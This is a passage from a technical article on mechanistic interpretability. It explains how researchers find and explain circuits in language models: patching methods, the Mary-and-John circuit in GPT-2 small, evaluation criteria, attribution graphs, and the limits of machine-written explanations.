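# Forms of algorithmic explanation in neural network circuit analysis

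## What circuit analysis finds and what is left to explain

In circuit analysis, researchers look for the parts of a trained neural network that produce one particular behaviour, then work out what those parts compute. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal computations. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers that determine these computations. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) divides the work into two stages. Researchers first find the circuit, a small subgraph of the network that is responsible for the behaviour, and then explain its parts in a form that a person can read. This explanation, or account, may be a diagram, a paragraph, an equation or a program.

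Software now does much of the first stage. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a library for circuit analysis, includes thirteen algorithms that search for circuits. The second stage still relies largely on a mix of data analysis and human judgement, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it through two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each earlier position a weight and copying in a weighted mixture of the information there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the numbers at each position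 separately, using many small units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much circuit analysis has focused on, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

Since every component adds its output to the stream, the final state is a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer *L* as

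$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens and each later term is what one layer's heads or MLP contributed. Any such intermediate value is an activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with every input. At the end the model turns the last state of the stream into one raw score per token in its vocabulary, the logit, and a higher logit makes that token a more probable next word.

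Given a sentence that opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small adds "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind this completion, and their sentence has since become the standard test case. They scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of the same pattern, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it also detects components that push against the right answer.

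### How ablation and patching single out a circuit

The simplest way to learn whether a component matters is to disable it, which researchers call ablation. They can set its activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name appears at that position but removed the information that one name occurs twice.

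Activation patching makes a narrower cut. The researcher gives a component the value it takes on a second, carefully chosen sentence, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered sentence and record the logit difference.
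3. Run the altered sentence again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved value, and see how far the logit difference moves back towards "Mary".

Repeating the third run for every head shows which heads carry information about who gave the drink. The comparison leaves out whatever the two sentences share, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a result holds only for the prompts used to get it. If the second sentence had kept the structure but changed the names, the same three runs would have shown where the model stores the names. Patching also misses any component whose activation is the same in both sentences, even if the task depends on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits for this reason.

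Copying from the original run into the altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose component C gives the right answer only when both A and B feed it correct information. Restoring A alone does not restore the answer, because B still holds the wrong value, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one restores the answer and corrupting one has no effect, so a researcher who corrupts them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Real models have this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

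The components and connections that survive this search make up the circuit. The usual test is to run it alone, with everything outside it ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define circuit faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. On a simpler ratio, without the ∅ terms, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues singled out keep 87% of the full model's score.

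A higher score does not always mean a better circuit. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads running alone gave the right label a larger margin than the intact model did, +0.89 against +0.55 on one kind of label. This is probably because the set omits components that lower the score, but those components are also part of the model's computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that the score also depends on the choice of ablation and that a good average can hide failures on single inputs. Discovery methods commonly average over a whole dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that the model uses the same computation for every example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines this assumption, which those methods leave untested.

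### Four accounts of one completion

Explaining how the model gets to "Mary" requires more than a list of 26 heads, and the same behaviour can be explained in quite different forms. The first three rows below condense descriptions by Wang and colleagues. The fourth follows a causal model (a set of named variables with rules connecting them) from *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024).

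| Form | How GPT-2 small gets to "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Plain language | The model answers with whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. |
| Pseudocode | `names = [Mary, John, John]`<br>`return the name that occurs once` |
| Diagram of head roles, in words | Arrows run from heads that detect a repeated name to heads that turn attention away from "John", and from those to heads that copy the remaining name to the output. |
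| Causal model | `SubjectFirst` = is the repeated name the first of the two? (No.)<br>`Answer` = the second name if `SubjectFirst`, otherwise the first. (Mary.) |

All four give the right answer, but they differ in what they imply about how the model works. The plain sentence is compatible with almost any mechanism. The pseudocode adds steps without locating them in the model, and the diagram ties each step to particular attention heads. The causal model uses an intermediate value, the position of the repeated name. That value captures only part of what Wang and colleagues found, since the heads they studied pass on both the name and its position, with position having the larger effect.

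### Why running the circuit does not test the account

A circuit is part of the network, and its heads keep their trained weights. When a researcher runs the circuit alone, those weights do all the computing, so the written explanation of the circuit has no effect on the result. If someone swapped the labels on the diagram or replaced the pseudocode with nonsense, the circuit's faithfulness score would still be 87%. Faithfulness tests whether the search found the right parts, and a separate test is needed to check whether the explanation of those parts is true.

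*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints an account of this circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The account reads well and names the main groups of heads, but its overview describes the middle group as suppressing the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads instead reduce the copying heads' attention to "John". The circuit scores the same under either description, so telling them apart takes a more targeted experiment. Wang and colleagues had done this by patching only the connection from the middle heads to the copying heads. Attention shifted back towards "John" and the logit difference dropped, which shows that the middle heads do affect the output through the copying heads' attention.

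Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations can fit one circuit. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, keeping only the readings consistent with its activations. The average circuit allowed 535.8 complete readings, for a total of 45,543. Researchers cannot choose among a circuit's readings just by running it, because they all describe the same weights.

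A toy network with spare capacity may exaggerate the problem. The number of readings fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions at once, up to four. But it rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Nobody can enumerate the readings of a language model's circuit, so it is not known which effect is stronger in language models.

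How much the surplus matters depends on the purpose. All 45,543 readings predict the same outputs for XOR, so any of them will do for prediction, but someone who wants to know which steps the network carries out can't tell which reading is right.

### Prediction, generalization and verification

An account can serve three uses, and each has its own check.

One way to test an explanation of a network is to write down what it predicts for an input that wasn't used to build it, then run the network and compare. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Predictions also need a baseline, and Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people predict a model correctly with an explanation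 than without one. On ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, an explanation can hardly improve people's predictions. GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, so an English speaker who has never heard of attention heads could predict its choice between the two names almost perfectly.

An account generalizes if it correctly predicts the model's behavior on a new kind of input, which can be tested by varying something the original sentences held constant. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sets this standard by equating a network's algorithm with a complete causal graph of how it will generalize. Wang and colleagues tried such a change by inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occur twice. The accounts in the table give different results for these passages. The plain-language sentence still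 predicts "Mary", the pseudocode returns nothing because no name occurs only once, and `SubjectFirst` is undefined when both names repeat. GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of these passages, compared with less than 1% of ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, which rules out the extra text as the cause. The accounts based on detecting a repeated name therefore correctly identify which inputs cause problems, but none of the four predicts the 23% error rate.

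Verifying an account means confirming that its steps occur in the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's steps match the model's own. The XOR readings show that matching outputs cannot establish explanatory faithfulness. An interchange intervention can supply evidence for it. If GPT-2 small uses `SubjectFirst`, some activation must store its value, and replacing that activation with the one from a sentence where the repeated name comes first should switch the answer from "Mary" to "John". A proof instead starts from the weights and uses the account's steps to derive how the network must behave on a whole class of inputs, including those nobody has run.

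## Drawing the circuit as a diagram of component roles

A role diagram shows a circuit as labelled boxes joined by arrows. Each box stands for a group of components that do the same job, and each arrow shows that one group uses another's output. The best-known example is Wang and colleagues' diagram for the Mary-and-John sentences, a task they call indirect object identification because the answer is the person who receives the drink. It sorts 26 attention heads into seven groups. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that change the logits directly and then for the heads that those depend on. They studied what each group attends to and what it writes, then named it.

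### Tracing back from the output

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not by what route, because a change in one head spreads through every later layer. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a single route. It changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver, which can be the final logits or the input of another head. As in their ablations, the altered sentence has three unrelated names. They tested each head like this:

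1. Run the model on the original and the altered sentence and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the head's output from the altered one. Hold every other head at its original output and record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it run normally and measure the logit difference.

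Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through them, so a large drop in step 3 means the model relies on the direct connection.

Only a few heads had a large effect when the logits were the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attend mostly to "Mary", so the next step was to find out what makes them do so.

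An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and it attends most where query and key match. It then copies information, called the value, from where it attends. Wang and colleagues took the three heads' queries as the next receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect those queries. They traced the values of those four back to heads that work at the second "John", and the keys of some of these back to two heads in layers 2 and 4.

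### The evidence behind each role name

The finished diagram runs the other way, from input to output. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Previous-token and induction heads get the same information in two steps: previous-token heads copy "John" onto the word after it, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" then attend to the word that followed the earlier "John". S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the result to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", so the name movers copy the remaining name.

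| Role | Heads | Main evidence for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | On random text, 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token. |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | On random text, these two attend to the preceding token more than any other heads do. |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | On repeated random text, 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token that came next last time and raise its logit. |
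| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Patching their path to the name movers' queries moves attention back to "John". |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy scores are above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The copy score with the sign reversed is 98%, against 12% for an average head. |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | They affect the output more once the name movers are gone. |

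The copy score is the most direct of these tests. Wang and colleagues took the state of the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the weights that determine what a head writes, and converted the result to logits. The score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the original name ranked among the top five tokens. Because the calculation assumes that the head attends only to that name, it tests copying separately from attention. In a second test, on real sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

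Support for the early roles is weaker. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time to check whether the duplicate-token heads' query and key weights detect matching tokens, or whether their output weights copy positions. They also did not fully analyze the induction heads' weights. They did test what the two groups pass on by patching in their outputs from altered sentences. Changing the position of the first "John" caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the name caused less than 8%. The heads therefore supply a position, but it remains unclear how the induction heads produce it.

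A single box can also hide differences between its members. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random-text test for duplicates, and Wang and colleagues call it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it spreads its attention over other words. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are fuzzy induction heads for a similar reason.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. In their notation, *F(C)* is the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit *C* work normally, *M* is the full model, and *C* \ *K* is *C* without the set of heads *K*.

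- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set *K* inside the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head *v* there should be some set *K* for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives the 87% recovery. Completeness is a stricter criterion, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, *C₁* and *C₂*, and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds only *C₁* will measure perfect faithfulness. But removing *C₁* from both the proposed circuit and the full model leaves the circuit empty while the model still works through *C₂*, which shows that the proposed circuit is incomplete.

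A circuit of 26 heads has too many possible sets *K* to test them all. Random sets and whole groups gave low incompleteness scores. Wang and colleagues then used a greedy search, which builds *K* one head at a time by adding whichever sampled head raises the score most. This found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). One of them combined a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads. These mixed sets don't correspond to any box in the diagram, so their high scores show that something is missing but don't identify it.

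Faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse diagram, because a reduced circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Tests on random sets of heads and whole groups of heads were enough to show that the reduced circuit was incomplete. Each of the full circuit's 26 heads accounted for at least 1% of the logit difference under some choice of *K*, which is a low bar for minimality.

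None of these scores covers the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". Although the diagram contains only attention heads, the heads cannot do the task by themselves.

### Do backup heads wait for a failure?

The backup heads resemble the second circuit in the OR example. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating all three name movers and repeating the path patching, and described them as heads that do not normally move the name to the output. The criteria for including a head were somewhat arbitrary, since Wang and colleagues kept the eight that had no other role and an effect above 2%. Before the ablation, four of the eight resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and the other two favoured "John".

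Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. The ablation reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in any test of single heads in the intact model. Their method measures how much more a head matters once the name movers are ablated. It separated documented backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

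The same work tests completeness more narrowly by comparing how much the circuit and the model each lose when the name movers are removed. These amounts differed by 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Replacing the documented backups with the eight heads the new method ranked highest reduced the difference to 0.24.

However, a contribution of 0.57 before any ablation suggests that the backups were never dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by weakening the name movers gradually, moving the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps towards their values for the same sentence with the names exchanged. If a head switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In seven of the ten later heads they tested, the contribution instead rose roughly in a straight line as the name movers'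 signal weakened. They conclude that this signal suppresses the seven heads' contribution even in the intact model, and that ablation removes the suppression.

The heads' responses do not match their labels in the diagram. The response was by far the strongest in 10.7, a negative name mover, and also appeared in 10.0, a name mover. Two of the labelled backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. The measurements are evidence against a sudden switch, though they can't establish that the relationship is exactly linear. On this evidence, "backup" describes what researchers see after an ablation but is misleading about what the heads do in the intact model.

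### Role names outside the task

A role name describes what a head does on one task, but the head may do something broader. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training data. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". When they removed everything the head does except suppress predicted repeats, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

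On the Mary-and-John sentences, the predicted repeat is the right answer, so the head appears to work against the task. The label "negative name mover" is accurate there, but it doesn't suggest that the head would also suppress "love". The broader description also explains part of the compensation after an ablation, because the negative heads have less to suppress when the name movers stop predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads.

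Induction heads got their name in another setting, for continuing a repeated pattern. After "John went ... John", such a head raises the logit of "went". In this circuit, induction heads also attend to "went", but the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". A reader who knows the usual role of induction heads would therefore expect the model to write "went", which plays no part in the answer.

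Other models may also divide the work differently. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the head that most helps suppress the repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, that head attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John", much as an S-inhibition head does. But its output lowers the logit of "John" directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by changing where the name movers attend. A head's role therefore cannot be determined from its attention pattern alone.

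### How far circuits belong to their tasks

Naming a circuit after a task suggests that the circuit is specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five language models and six tasks, including indirect object identification, addition and science questions. They used two automated search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate each component's importance without patching components one by one. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

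When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent across examples of a task. The typical example shared 88.6% of its components with the task's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

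Single MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 or 26.8 points more damage, depending on the method, but the typical example shared less than 5% of its neurons with the task's circuit. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification, however, left accuracy unchanged.

The overlap between circuits explains the low specificity. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of search method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

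These results apply less directly to a diagram made only of attention heads, because MLP layers account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. But the three shared heads were general-purpose too. One mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Li and Subramani's results weaken the case for treating shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm, as earlier researchers had, since a component may appear in both circuits simply because the model needs it for everything. They propose ablating the circuit and checking whether performance on unrelated tasks drops as much. This test takes little compute, but Wang and colleagues' three criteria don't include it.

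### Diagrams of sparse networks

Components are hard to label partly because a head or neuron in an ordinary network usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Some researchers therefore train networks whose parts are easier to label. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position, which pushes each neuron to specialize. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons and used each description to predict when that neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

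Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of 11 neurons for this prediction. Early neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", and others respond to a hungry character or a name. Later neurons promote verbs and finally "eat".

They scored the circuit with two ratios. Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" with only the circuit's neurons active, divided by the full model's probability, and it was 0.95. The second ratio, which they call completeness, is the same calculation with only the circuit's neurons removed, so lower is better. It was 0.2, whereas removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. They also tested one of the labels by setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply,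 while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

Across this prompt and 15 others, the circuits needed a median of 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, and only one failed to reach it within 50. Small circuits can still miss alternative routes. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to reproduce 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them left 90% of that probability intact. The OR problem therefore also occurs in a model built to be readable.

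These diagrams also cover less than the one for Mary and John. Each explains a single prompt, and the boxes are all MLP neurons, so they don't show how attention heads carry the information from "hungry" to the end of the sentence. The model is also small and was trained only on children's stories.

### What a reader can compute from a diagram

A reader can use the Mary-and-John diagram alone to work out the answer to an ordinary sentence, and whether some interventions, such as cutting the arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, will raise or lower the logit difference. But the arrows have no numbers on them, so the reader can't calculate the size of the change.

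Sometimes even the direction is out of reach. Wang and colleagues reversed the two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, the name and the position, separately and together, and found that the results roughly followed

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ (position) and $S_{\text{tok}}$ (name) are 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one. Reversing only the position gives −1.32, so the model should switch to "John". Reversing only the name gives +1.32, so it should stay with "Mary". The measured values were −0.99 and +1.77. Wang and colleagues derived the equation from these same experiments, so the agreement is not an independent test. But it contains information that the diagram lacks, since the diagram has the same arrow for both signals.

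A reader can use a diagram for calculation if it includes the weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained on Python code in which as few as about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Their circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar performance. One diagram shows a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and an attention head uses this neuron to locate the mark. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and the head copies that value to the end of the string. Because the diagram includes the weights, a reader can follow the sign from the opening mark to the model's choice of closing mark.

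In another of these circuits, the model determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. However, explaining each circuit at this level of detail took about a day of a researcher's work, and sparse models take much more compute to train and run than ordinary ones.

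## Telling the mechanism in plain language

The labels in a role diagram are already in plain language, and researchers often go further by describing the whole circuit as a series of steps, such as "the model recalls that Dallas is in Texas, then recalls the capital of Texas." These descriptions are easy to follow, but it is harder to say what the network would have to do for them to be false.

### How an attribution graph becomes a story

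Many recent plain-language accounts start from an attribution graph, a map of the internal steps behind one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to build one. Since single neurons are hard to label, they train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For their 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

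A replacement that agrees half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. With attention held fixed, features influence each other linearly, and the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

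$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection, added up over every route that doesn't pass through another feature. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The last stage is to describe the mechanism in words. A researcher reads the text snippets on which a feature is most active, looks at the tokens it promotes and gives it a short label. The researcher then groups features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes, and the arrows between supernodes show the order of the steps. This can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

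### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could work out the state first, or it could have memorized that Dallas and Austin go together in such sentences. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside this route, so a two-step description covers only part of the graph.

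The researchers ran their tests in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. To test the middle step most directly, the researchers took "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland and activated them while inhibiting the "Texas" features. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why changing the state features produces another state's capital.

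The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which kept them from adjusting their explanation to fit the results. However, some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their procedure holds activations at the changed values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer must therefore match the graph. They therefore give most weight to the model's final output.

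Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using *ADAG*, a system that groups and describes components automatically. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The group matters in roughly the way its label suggests, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer, which the two-step sentence doesn't explain. The remaining probability could come from a shortcut or from information about Texas elsewhere in the model.

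Fixing the attention patterns leaves a larger gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads moved it. For the Mary-and-John sentence, this would leave out a central step, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Ameisen and colleagues suspect a similar omission in their example of the model completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, probably because it acts mainly through attention. Error nodes also leave a gap. They have no incoming arrows and nobody can label them, so an explanation based on the features omits whatever they contribute. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are drawn from those successes.

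### Letting a language model label and group

Patel and colleagues automated the manual stage for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text snippets and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, then uses the descriptions to sort the features into supernodes. They tried this on 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The method found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. Silencing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it. The two-step account therefore holds in this model for many prompts besides the one about Dallas.

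To judge the groups, they gave a language model a group's description and asked which of ten features belonged to it. The model chose correctly 80.8% of the time for machine-made groups and 66.6% for human-made groups of similar size, while guessing would be correct 10% of the time. Groups score well if their members have similar descriptions, whether or not those members have the same function in the network. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

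Arora and colleagues come closer to describing function by stating which input words drive each group and which outputs it promotes. A second language model then predicts these effects from the description alone. For the Texas circuit, the correlation between predicted and real input effects was 0.779 for a human expert's descriptions and 0.774 for machine-written ones. For output effects, it was 0.648 for the expert's descriptions and 0.812 for the machine-written ones. The researchers kept the best of 20 machine-written descriptions each time, which favours the machine.

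Labels produced this way can still mislead about causes. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that got harmful medical advice from Llama in 28% of attempts. Silencing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as one would expect from the name. Silencing another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", lowered the rate to 0%, although its name would also lead one to expect an increase.

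### When a language model writes the whole account

In the Dallas example, people turned the groups into sentences. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model for this step. Mahale first chose six important heads in GPT-2 small by activation patching on 50 Mary-and-John sentences. The language model received the heads' names, their attention percentages and GPT-2's confidence, and wrote a one- or two-sentence explanation. Mahale also filled in a fixed template for comparison. For the standard sentence, the template text attributes the answer to heads 9.9 and 9.6 copying "Mary". The language model's text names only head 9.9 and adds that it gives 66.5% of its attention to "Mary" and 7.0% to "John".

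The language model's texts scored 99% for quality and the templates scored 60%. But the score only checks whether a text contains five items: a head's name, an attention percentage, the predicted word and each of the two people's names. The template contains no percentage and never mentions John, so it always loses two of the five points. A false explanation with all five items would get full marks. Neither kind of text mentions the heads that turn attention away from "John", and the score has no penalty for that omission.

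Mahale also reports two measures of faithfulness, which test the six heads rather than the text. Sufficiency, the sum of the heads' contributions as a share of the full logit difference, was 100%. Comprehensiveness, the share of the logit difference lost when the heads are ablated, was 22%. Mahale attributes the low figure to backup mechanisms, which fits what Wang and colleagues found. But ablating six random heads removed 28.8%, so by this measure the cited heads matter less than randomly chosen ones.

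ELIA, a web application described by Eidt and Feldhus (2026) in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, checks the explanations it generates. A model that can read images receives a picture of the circuit graph and a summary of the most active features, then writes a narrative for non-specialists. The same model lists the factual claims in its narrative, and a program compares them with the analysis data, using the model again for claims too abstract to look up. The system verified 45 of 46 claims in overviews of circuits, 132 of 137 about smaller subnetworks and 120 of 125 about single features.

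An example in the appendix shows what verification involved. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the narrative describes a feature for "country-related terms" becoming active in layer 10. The checker found a feature with that label in layer 10 and passed the claim. However, the same model had written both the narrative and the label, and the checker did not test whether the label was right. Another claim, that early layers encode the fundamental elements of the text, passed because it agrees with a general principle about early layers, so it would pass for any prompt.

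Comparing a written explanation with the analysis data catches invented numbers and features, but not wrong labels or untested causal claims. Checking those requires intervening on the network and seeing whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

Comprehension tests don't show whether an explanation is true. In a study with 18 computer science students, even novices answered 95% of ELIA's comprehension questions correctly, but they might have done as well with a clear, false narrative. Automatic measures can also mislead. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, found that tautologies with no explanatory content can match or beat real explanations on standard measures of text quality.

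### Guessing which feature will change the answer

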